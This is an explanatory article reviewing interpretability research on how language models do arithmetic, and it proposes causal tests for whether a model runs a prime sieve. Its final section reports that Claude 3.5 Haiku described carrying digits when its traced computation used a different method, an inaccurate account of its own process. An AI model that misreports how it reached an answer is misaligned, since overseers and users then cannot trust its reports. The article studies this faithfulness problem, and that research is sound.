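Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) use "226 − 68 =" as their running example in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. Meta's Llama 3 8B, the model they studied most closely, receives this as four tokens and produces 158 in one forward pass. In each of its 32 layers, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons then work on one token position at a time. A neuron becomes active when the list of numbers at that position matches a certain pattern. It then adds its own fixed pattern of values to the list, which can raise the scores of particular answers.

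A probe is a small classifier trained to read a quantity from a network's internal values. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and token position to pick the answer from 1,000 possibilities. The probes succeeded only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onward. This suggests that the model forms its answer there, although a probe can find information that the model never uses.

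Activation patching tests whether a part of the network affects the answer. The researchers run the model on one problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and save the output of one part. They then run it on "226 − 68 =" with the saved output in place of the part's normal output. If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, that part affects the answer.

Ablation means switching off part of a model by setting that part's output to zero or to its average over many problems. If the answer changes, the model was relying on that part. If it doesn't, the part may be irrelevant, or other parts may have made up for its loss.

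### A network that adds by rotation

The clearest success with such methods came from a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 and 50 give 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those and failed on the others, but after about 10,000 rounds of training it got nearly all of the others right.

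By then it was adding much as a clock does. Five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because the hand turns past 12 and starts again. The network does the same on a circle with 113 positions:

1. It turns each number into a point on the circle. The point for a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It combines the points for a and b into the point for a + b, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
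3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. The network uses five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five had equal weight, the right answer to 100 + 50 would score 5 in total, while its neighbour 38 would score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues found regular waves throughout the network and the two identities in the values that its neurons passed on to the output. The formula in step 3 accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores. When they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple wave formulas, accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output sharply increased the error, and removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. Those last two results are the most convincing, because they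 show that the network relies on the waves and little else.

The number codes also contained a sixth frequency, which the later parts of the network barely used. A probe might have detected it and made it seem important.

The rotation method had been developing for thousands of training rounds before accuracy on new pairs improved. The network still held its memorised answers during that time, and accuracy improved only as training removed them. One network can therefore hold both memorised answers and an algorithm for the same task. A language model might likewise have memorised π(100) and also have some way of working out π(137).

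### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks learn the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One used the clock method. The other, whose attention could not vary with the input, also placed the numbers on circles but then took the midpoint between the points for the two numbers being added.

A 12-hour clock face shows why this works. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 8 and 8 all add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each sum has its own line, so the network can identify the sum by finding the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like pizza slices, which gives the method its name.

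The pizza method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. A pizza network's score for the right answer should therefore depend on how far apart the two numbers are, while a clock network's should not. Zhong and colleagues found this difference. When they limited the pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the clock network. The full pizza network avoids most mistakes because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the others.

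Both full networks can add well, so their answers alone would not reveal which method each one uses. The clock and the pizza differ in detail, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats them as two versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders.

Researchers can also miss an algorithm by using the wrong mathematical tool. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply modulo a prime turn multiplication into addition by using exponents. For example, modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. This simple method shows up when the networks are analysed with waves suited to multiplication. Earlier analysis used waves suited to addition, which made the networks seem to use a complicated mix of many frequencies.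 A failed search for a sieve might likewise mean only that the researchers had looked for the wrong kind of pattern.

### Many partial rules in Llama 3

Language models learn from general text, which does less to push them toward a single, tidy method for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J without training them further on arithmetic. The problems covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division, with inputs from 0 to 300 and answers that fit in one token.

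The researchers first used patching to find the circuit, meaning the parts of the network that account for most of its arithmetic performance. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation sign to the position of the equals sign. Neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20.

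To check the circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average values and measured how much of the right answer's score remained. They call this measure faithfulness. It is 0 when the whole network is averaged out and 1 when the network is intact, and the circuit reached 0.96. Because faithfulness is based on the right answer's score, this doesn't mean that the circuit alone gets 96% of problems right.

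This first circuit included every neuron, which made a high score easier to reach. But the researchers then found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough in the second half of the network. That is about 3,200 neurons over 16 layers for each operation, and the operations share only some of them.

Many of these neurons follow recognisable patterns. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when an input is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder, when a digit has a certain value, or when the two inputs are equal. Each pattern also fits many wrong answers. Nikankin and colleagues propose that the model gets 158 by adding up many small increases in score, and call this a "bag of heuristics".

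They matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one rule. For a rule that covers 1,000 problems, for instance, they took the 1,000 problems to which a neuron contributed most and checked whether at least 60% fitted the rule. This test is demanding for narrow rules but not for broad ones, because a neuron that had nothing to do with even numbers would still overlap with the rule "the first number is even" about half the time. The 91% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the ablations matter more.

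In one experiment, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule. Accuracy, initially 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by a smaller average on other problems. In another experiment, they switched off neurons from several of the rules that applied to a chosen problem. This did far more damage than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. The labels therefore predict which neurons the model relies on to solve a given problem.

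The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, contrary to the expectation that it would fail where too few rules applied. In the problems it got wrong, those neurons' combined push toward the right answer was slightly weaker. Saved copies of Pythia from earlier in training showed that the rules developed gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

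Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither store all the answers nor run one robust algorithm. They acknowledge that people chose the categories of rules, so the models' own categories might differ. They also studied only models that read several digits as one token, and models that read each digit separately may work differently.

Llama 3 8B answered 97% of the additions correctly, but GPT-J answered only 23% correctly and Pythia 30%. The researchers looked for circuits using only problems that a model got right, so their account of GPT-J's addition describes only the minority of problems it solved.

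### Waves and spirals

Other researchers have found more order in the same kinds of models. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 XL after training it further on sums of numbers up to 260, such as "Put together 15 and 93." After this training, the model got 99.74% of the sums right.

Some parts of the network raised the scores of all the numbers near 108. Others raised the scores of all even numbers, or of all numbers ending in 8. The rough size only has to separate 108 from 98 and 118, because the last digit rules out the other nearby numbers. Zhou and colleagues call these signals Fourier features, after the mathematical method of breaking a pattern into waves. A slow wave gives the rough size, and fast waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers give the remainders.

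The features come partly from training on ordinary text. A network of the same design, trained on addition from scratch, had no high-frequency waves and made more mistakes. When such a network was given the number embeddings of a pretrained model, it learned to add perfectly.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that language models use the clock method. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99. In all three models, the internal representation of a number resembles a helix (a spiral). One part of it grows steadily with the number, while other parts move in circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

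To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, they replaced its code for a number with the closest fitting helix. For addition, this had about 86% of the effect of patching in the real code. A polynomial curve had only 37%. They then traced the helices through the network's 28 layers:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
2. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b.
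3. Neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons combine the two helices using the same identities as the rotation network, but they could not isolate that calculation. Their evidence shows that a helix for the sum appears and that the answer depends on it, though the neurons could produce that helix in another way. They also acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods working together. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other two models.

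Wave-shaped number codes seem to be common. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports them in six models from three families. But waves alone are weak evidence of any particular method. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds the same peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in counts of how often each number appears in text, presumably because people favour round numbers. It also shows that even when a peak is strong, a simple classifier can't always read the corresponding remainder from the number codes.

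Waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers would have limited use in finding primes, because they encode only a number's last digit.

### A circuit for each digit

People usually add numbers column by column, and some models seem to do something similar. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of neurons that each control one digit of the answer. In their main tests, Llama 3 8B and 70B and OLMo 2 7B added and subtracted three-digit numbers.

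Researchers ran a model on 347 + 231 (578) and patched in one group's activity from 261 + 512 (773). If that group controls only the units, the answer should become 573, with the last digit from the second sum and the rest from the first. In Llama 3 8B, patching produced the expected mixture in 51% of additions for the units group, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were much lower in Llama 3 70B, down to 7.5% for the tens in subtraction.

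Most of the patches in the larger model therefore didn't change its most likely answer. When a patch had an effect, though, it mainly made the expected mixture more likely, rather than an answer with several changed digits. This is good evidence that the groups have separate roles. The groups are also large, together containing on average about 60% of the neurons in each layer that Baeumel and colleagues examined in Llama 3 8B, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

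Baeumel and colleagues mainly tested sums that don't require carrying. In a separate test, they took the units from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and patched them into 347 + 231. The model tended to answer 572 rather than 582, so the patch changed the units digit without carrying the 1. The model can normally carry, so some other part of the network must handle this step of column addition, but they didn't find which part.

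A model that writes one digit at a time, such as Gemma 2 9B, needs to produce only the 5 of 578 in its first forward pass. Baeumel and colleagues found no group for the units digit in Gemma 2 9B during that pass. Such a model would need two passes to write 25, the number of primes up to 100.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

A model with one general method for subtraction should use much the same parts however the problem is worded. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this on Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models. They gave each model the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, with answers from 0 to 999.

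Llama 3 8B got 75.4% of multiplications right when they were written as symbols, 96.9% as code and 65.3% as word problems. Yet many of the most important neurons were the same for all three forms. Switching off these shared neurons made the models much worse at arithmetic, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues then took problems that Llama 3 8B had solved in one form but not in another. They copied the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful attempt into the failed one. When the successful attempt was in code or words and the failed one was in symbols, this corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. They conclude that the failures come from a different state of the same circuit, not from a separate circuit.

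The 97% may overstate how much of the calculation the shared neurons do. The researchers patched neurons from layer 16 onward, and their probes could usually read the answer from layer 19 onward, so some of the patched neurons may have carried the finished answer from one attempt to the other. The experiments that switched neurons off are better evidence of a shared mechanism.

The neurons' roles were also less stable than the title suggests. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same kinds of rules in all three forms, though the kinds usually overlapped. The study covers only simple arithmetic in base models, which have not been trained further as chat assistants.

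### When many heuristics make an algorithm

The table compares the studies of language models. All the models in it date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest has 70 billion weights, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

| Study | Models | Problems | Method described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J | Four operations, inputs 0 to 300 | Many partial rules |
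| Zhou and colleagues | Mainly GPT-2 XL | Addition, inputs 0 to 260 | Rough size plus remainders |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Addition, inputs 0 to 99 | Rotation of helices |
| Baeumel and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Addition and subtraction, three-digit numbers | A circuit for each digit |
| Naganna and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B | Four operations, answers 0 to 999 | Partial rules shared across formats |

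Nikankin and colleagues, who found a bag of heuristics, and Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found the clock method, both studied GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, so their different conclusions can't come only from a difference between models. But they used different number ranges and prompts. GPT-J got 80.5% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's additions right, compared with 23% of Nikankin and colleagues'.

The models' mistakes are the best argument that they lack an algorithm. A subtraction algorithm would always give the right answer, but the rules in Llama 3 8B only make it more likely, and the model fails when their combined effect is a little too weak. Someone who knows column subtraction may get 226 − 68 wrong, but not because too few rules made 158 more likely.

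The best counterargument is that partial rules can together determine an exact answer. Suppose one rule limits the result to numbers between 150 and 180, another to even numbers, and a third to numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit all three. If a fourth rule requires a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, the result must be 158. A system that applied such rules correctly to every pair of numbers would be carrying out an algorithm, even though no single rule subtracts.

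Baeumel and colleagues also suggest that some of the heuristics are fragments of digit circuits. For example, a neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999 is responding to a hundreds digit of 9, and they found such a neuron in the group for the hundreds. They checked only a small selection of neurons, so the suggestion is plausible but not established. They note that Anthropic researchers found a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with one pathway for the rough size of the result and another for its last digit.

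The rotation network adds up scores from five circles, much as heuristics add up small contributions, but it is an algorithm because one short formula covers all five circles and every pair of numbers. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the neurons with the formula, the network still worked. Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons but didn't replace them with the rules they had assigned to them, so they didn't show that the rules alone are enough to subtract. Kantamneni and Tegmark came closer in GPT-J, where wave formulas for the most important neurons preserved about 75% of the performance.

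A label such as "the result is between 150 and 180" also leaves part of the calculation unexplained, since the neuron needs some information about the result before it can respond. A neuron can detect a range fairly easily by comparing the rough sizes of the two inputs. Detecting a multiple of 8 requires a more exact method, such as the rotation that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose. The two accounts may therefore describe different stages of the same process.

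A model may also use both kinds of method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) makes this point about comparing quantities, a different task, and acknowledges that its tests don't rule out exact computation. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says that a unified account of how these models do arithmetic "remains open". The evidence that the models compute small sums is much stronger than the evidence that they use any one algorithm to do it.

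Whether a model uses the sieve doesn't depend on how this dispute is settled. Even if a large set of rules for π(N) qualified as an algorithm, it would not be the sieve unless the network also marked candidates and stepped through multiples. The next step would be to state those requirements precisely enough to test them inside a network.

### Has anyone traced primes?

No published study appears to have traced how a large language model counts primes or decides whether a number is prime. The closest findings come from Nikankin and colleagues, who matched neurons to remainders. Their list of divisors includes 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Reliable detectors for multiples of those six primes would be enough to determine whether any number up to 288 is prime.

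These neurons may not be reliable enough for that. A neuron could be labeled with only a 60% overlap, and a detector that misses many multiples of 7 would let composites such as 91 pass as primes. Some of the neurons also respond to a remainder other than 0. The researchers observed them only while the models were doing arithmetic, so nobody knows whether they are active when a user asks about primes.

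Counting primes also requires the network to deal with numbers that are not in the question. In "226 − 68 =", the neurons respond to the two numbers given and to the result. A question about the primes up to 100 doesn't mention 91, so to sieve in a single pass, the network would have to represent 91 and all the other candidates itself.

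## How to look for a sieve inside a model

If a model uses the sieve, it marks 91 as composite, and removing that mark should change its count of primes. Researchers who can read and change the model's internal values can test such predictions with causal abstraction, which checks whether changing a step in a written-out algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching step in the network.

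### Swapping one step of a calculation

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The network might add the first two and then the third, as a person would. Testing whether it does so takes three stages.

1. Write the algorithm as variables with causes between them. Here x and y determine S = x + y, and S and z determine the answer.
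2. Choose a part of the network that might hold S.
3. Run the network on 4, 5, 6 and save the values at that part. Then run it on 1, 2, 3 with the saved values in their place.

The normal answer for 1, 2, 3 is 6. If the chosen part holds S, the swap replaces 3 with 9, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. If the part holds the finished total, the answer should be 15, and if it holds only x, the answer should be 9.

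Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. It is a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the exact answer beforehand. The researcher repeats the swap for many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a score of 100% means the algorithm describes the network exactly, and a lower score means it does so approximately.

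This score can be low even when every ordinary answer is right. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network with two true-or-false inputs that answers correctly for all four combinations. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, so there are 32 possible swaps, 16 for each variable. In six of them, the network's output differs from the algorithm's, which makes the score 81.25%. The network therefore doesn't reach its answers in quite the same way as the algorithm.

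Finding the right part of the network is difficult because the neurons that encode a variable usually encode other things too. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the usual remedy, distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. The search treats the values at a layer as a point in space and looks for directions in that space, each a weighted mixture of many neurons. It adjusts the directions until swapping values along them gives the algorithm's answers as often as possible. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies these methods to arithmetic in Llama and concludes that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, such as days of the week.

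### A proposed test on 91 and 97

What follows is a proposal for primes, and all its results are predictions.

The simplest case is a pair of questions, "Is 91 prime?" and "Is 97 prime?". Suppose the algorithm has four yes-or-no variables, for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and answers "not prime" if any of them is yes, which is correct for every number from 11 to 120. Only "divisible by 7" is yes for 91, and all four are no for 97. If the model uses this algorithm, swapping the value of "divisible by 7" between the two runs should make it call 91 prime and 97 not prime.

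Reversing both answers isn't enough, though, because swapping a part of the network that holds the finished answer would also reverse them. The researcher needs pairs for which the two possibilities predict different answers.

| Number in the question | Value copied from | Answer if the part holds "divisible by 7" | Answer if the part holds the finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 97 | Prime | Prime |
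| 97 | 91 | Not prime | Not prime |
| 97 | 85 | Prime | Not prime |
| 84 | 97 | Not prime | Prime |

The number 85 is composite (5 × 17), but its value for "divisible by 7" is no, as it is for 97. Although 84 is a multiple of 7, it stays composite without that mark because it is also divisible by 2 and 3. A further check is to copy the value from 77 into the run on 97. The original test used 91, which is 7 × 13, so a part that responds to multiples of 13 could pass it. That part would not respond to 77, which is 7 × 11.

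The choice of pairs also affects the score. There are 12,100 ordered pairs of numbers from 11 to 120, and swapping "divisible by 7" should change the answer for only 792 of them. In most of the others, both or neither of the numbers are divisible by 7, or another prime already rules the number out. If a model answers these questions correctly, a researcher could swap a part that has nothing to do with 7, see no change, and still report an accuracy of 93.5%, so the swaps that should change the answer need a separate score.

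The same idea works for counting. In a run for N = 100, the researcher can replace the marks made by 7 with those from a run for N = 48, where the sieve stops before reaching 7. This puts 49, 77 and 91 back in the list, so the count should rise from 25 to 28.

Legendre's sum would also give 28 if someone left out 7, because it would wrongly count the same three numbers as primes. But the sum contains only totals, so it has no separate mark on 91 to clear.

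### Telling a sieve from trial division

The test on 91 and 97 can't distinguish a sieve from trial division, which also rules out 91 because of 7. A better test changes the current multiple, which a sieve stores as it steps from one multiple to the next and trial division doesn't have. Suppose a sieve has just crossed out 70, and the researcher replaces the stored 70 with 84. The sieve should then skip 77 and 84 and cross out 91 and 98. 84 is already out as a multiple of 2, but 77 survives, so the count should be 26.

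The order of the work is another clue, since a sieve handles one prime at a time and ordinary trial division tests one candidate at a time. This clue is weaker because the two-line textbook program also handles one prime at a time, though it is not a true sieve.

A researcher can also test whether later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose the researcher marks 5 as crossed out before the procedure reaches it. A sieve that starts at each prime's square would skip 5 and leave 25, 35, 55, 65, 85 and 95 in the list. With one prime lost and six composites added, the count would be 30. A network with a fixed set of detectors for 2, 3, 5 and 7 would lose only the 5 and give 24. Trial division can also give 30 if it divides only by primes it has already found, so this test distinguishes a fixed list of divisors from a procedure that builds its own.

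All these tests require separate steps, which a network that answers in one pass may not have. If it performs all its divisibility checks in parallel, the marks for every combination of a prime and a candidate appear together, with no order and no current multiple. A sieve that crosses out 49, 56 and 63 at once has the same grid of marks as trial division that tests all three for divisibility by 7 at once, and swapping any mark has the same effect in both.

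Researchers might still be able to tell whether the network generates multiples or tests each candidate. The marks for 7 might all depend on a single value that sets where the multiples of 7 begin. If changing that value from 49 to 50 moves every mark by one place, that is good evidence that the network generates the multiples. If each mark depends only on its own candidate, the network is testing candidates. If researchers can't establish either, they can say that the model marks multiples of the primes up to √N, but not that it uses the sieve.

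### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

Training a probe is much easier than planning swaps. A researcher could train one to pick out the multiples of 7 from a model's internal values. Success would show that the values contain enough information to identify those multiples, but not that the model had identified them.

The probe may be doing the calculation itself. Suppose a layer contains only the digits of a number. Since 100 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 10 leaves a remainder of 3, a number with digits a, b and c is a multiple of 7 exactly when 2a + 3b + c is. For 91 (a = 0), this sum is 27 + 1 = 28. A flexible enough probe could learn this rule from the digits, even if the model never uses the number 7 for anything. Testing the probe on numbers outside its training data would rule out memorisation, but the probe could still be calculating the answer from the digits.

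The model may also contain information that it doesn't use. Geiger and colleagues designed a small network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) therefore uses probes to find what information is present and activation patching to test which information affects the output.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the internal values of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. Because the labels were random, a probe could learn them only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang call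 this second task a control task, and the gap between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks its selectivity.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes score about equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on meaningless labels, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about ELMo. For primes, a researcher could label one number in seven at random as "special" and train a second probe to find them. If it did nearly as well as the probe for multiples of 7, neither result would be good evidence about the model.

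The control has to match whatever shortcut the probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied values from different points in a model's written working. A probe could score well there just by detecting each value's position in the text, so one of the paper's controls gives every value from the same position the same random label. A probe for crossed-out numbers would need this control if the model had written out the list from 2 to 100, because the multiples of 7 appear at every seventh position.

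Control tasks have limits too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method, which looked highly selective by another test, reached 74.48% on random labels. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

Probes can still help researchers decide where to look. *Convergent Evolution* tested whether a linear probe could read remainders from the codes that models assign to number tokens before the first layer. In the table, a score of 0 means the probe did no better than guessing, and 100 means it was always right.

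| Model | Division by 2 | By 3 | By 5 | By 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.8 | −10.4 | 98.4 | −12.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 |

DeepSeek-V3, or divisibility by 3 in Llama 3 8B, would be a better starting point for the test on 91 and 97. Llama may still be able to recognise multiples of 7 despite the failure for 7, because later layers might work out the remainder when a question requires it. However, a probe of Llama's middle layer did no better in a separate test on numbers up to 999,999.

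### When the mapping does the work

Swaps avoid the problem of unused information, but they can still have the other problem with probes. A researcher has to choose how to map the network's values to the algorithm's variables, and a flexible enough mapping can implement the algorithm even if the network doesn't.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task if there are no limits on the mapping between them. They mainly assumed that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and can still lead to any possible answer, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers.

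A network that only stores which numbers are prime, with different internal values for every number, shows roughly how this can happen. An unrestricted mapping can label the values for 91 "divisible by 7" and those for 97 "not divisible by 7". When the researcher swaps the labels, the mapping has to turn the new combination back into internal values, and it can produce values that make the network output "prime" for 91, so the network passes the test without checking divisibility.

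Sutter and colleagues also tested this on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models read a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and had to name the recipient. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights, which could not do the task.

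An obvious response is to restrict the mapping. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear mappings, which can rotate the space of internal values but not bend it, the scores followed the 410-million-weight model's actual ability much more closely during training. They recommend linear mappings if there is reason to think the model stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it makes sense to run the same search on an untrained copy of the model as a control.

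Testing the mapping on new inputs is a more general safeguard. Sutter and colleagues fit their flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names. It worked on new sentences with those names but failed on sentences with different names. For primes, a researcher could fit the mapping on multiples of 7 such as 49 and 77, and then test it on 91 and 119 without adjusting it. We would not expect a mapping that had only attached a label to each number to work on the new ones.

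Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend this approach on philosophical grounds in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept the theorem, and even allow that a network "implements" every algorithm that some mapping can match to it, but they argue that most such claims explain very little. A good explanation predicts what happens in cases that nobody used to construct it. In their example, a child can tell whether two shapes are the same, whether two faces are the same, and whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child really uses a general method for comparing pairs, the method should also work when arrows replace the faces.

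This reply is convincing for primes, because the sieve gives definite predictions for new values of N. At N = 100, there should be no marks made by 11. At N = 137, there should be such marks, and removing them should change the count from 33 to 34, because 121 would survive. If a mapping fitted only on smaller N predicted this correctly, that would be strong evidence about the stopping rule. The evidence would still cover only the range tested, for the same reason that no finite set of answers can distinguish plus from every version of quus.

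### Several explanations for one network

Several explanations can fit a model even when the mapping is restricted. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's answers perfectly, with an average of 536 valid interpretations per circuit. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out. This search found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including mappings for both algorithms.

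When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. Keeping only the simplest interpretations didn't narrow them to one either.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so an experimenter has few chances to rule out an explanation. There are many more possible questions about primes, so fewer explanations might fit all the results. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

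Researchers have since found related problems in the methods they use on larger models. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard report in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) that small changes to the data or settings can produce very different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that an explanation can look accurate on the examples used to find it but fail on others.

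How much this matters depends on how the explanations differ. Two circuits that differ only in which neurons hold "divisible by 7" could each support the claim that the model sieves. But if one circuit has marks for individual candidates and the other has only a stored count, the claim is undecided. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) notes that Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits with different structures that carry out the same computation, but reports that its own alternative circuits are not interchangeable.

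*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that a model can run several algorithms for the same task at once. If a model ran a sieve but answered with a recalled count, the swap at N = 100 would miss the sieve. Repeating the swap at N = 137 would give the marks a better chance to affect the count, because the model is less likely to have stored that answer.

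## Asking the model how it got the answer

Anyone can ask a model how it got 25, while swapping values inside a network takes skill and access to its weights. The model's reply is called a self-explanation, and it is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. A model that replies "I used the Sieve of Eratosthenes" may be right. Researchers have tested how reliable such replies are by comparing models' accounts of themselves with what the models do.

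### 36 + 59

The clearest comparison is with addition. Asked for 36 + 59, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 at once. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that researchers traced this calculation through the model and found two paths working in parallel.

One path dealt with rough sizes. Parts of the network that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 activated another part that favours sums near 92. The other path dealt with last digits. A part that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 favoured answers ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

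The last-digit path works like a stored table of one-digit sums, and the model also uses it outside arithmetic problems. For example, the path helps the model produce the year 1995 (1959 + 36) in a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. When the researchers replaced the part for 6 and 9 with the part for 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998 instead, which is good evidence that the path affects the answer.

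The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The explanation was partly right, since the model did combine 6 and 9 to get a 5. But the trace showed no carrying, and the tens digit came from the rough estimate.

The model's mistakes might not have revealed this. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85, and so would a model whose rough estimate was too low. Only the pattern of errors over many sums would distinguish the two, because forgetting to carry always makes the answer too small, whereas a poor estimate could also make it too large, such as 105.

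Anthropic suggests that the model learned to describe addition by imitating people's written explanations, which involve carrying the 1, but learned to perform it differently. Those explanations don't cover how to get a sum right inside a network's layers, so the model had to develop a method that worked there during training.

If this is correct, a model might say it used the sieve whether it had sieved, recalled the number or estimated it, because texts that explain how to find all the primes up to 100 often teach the sieve. Its reply would then be little evidence that it had sieved.

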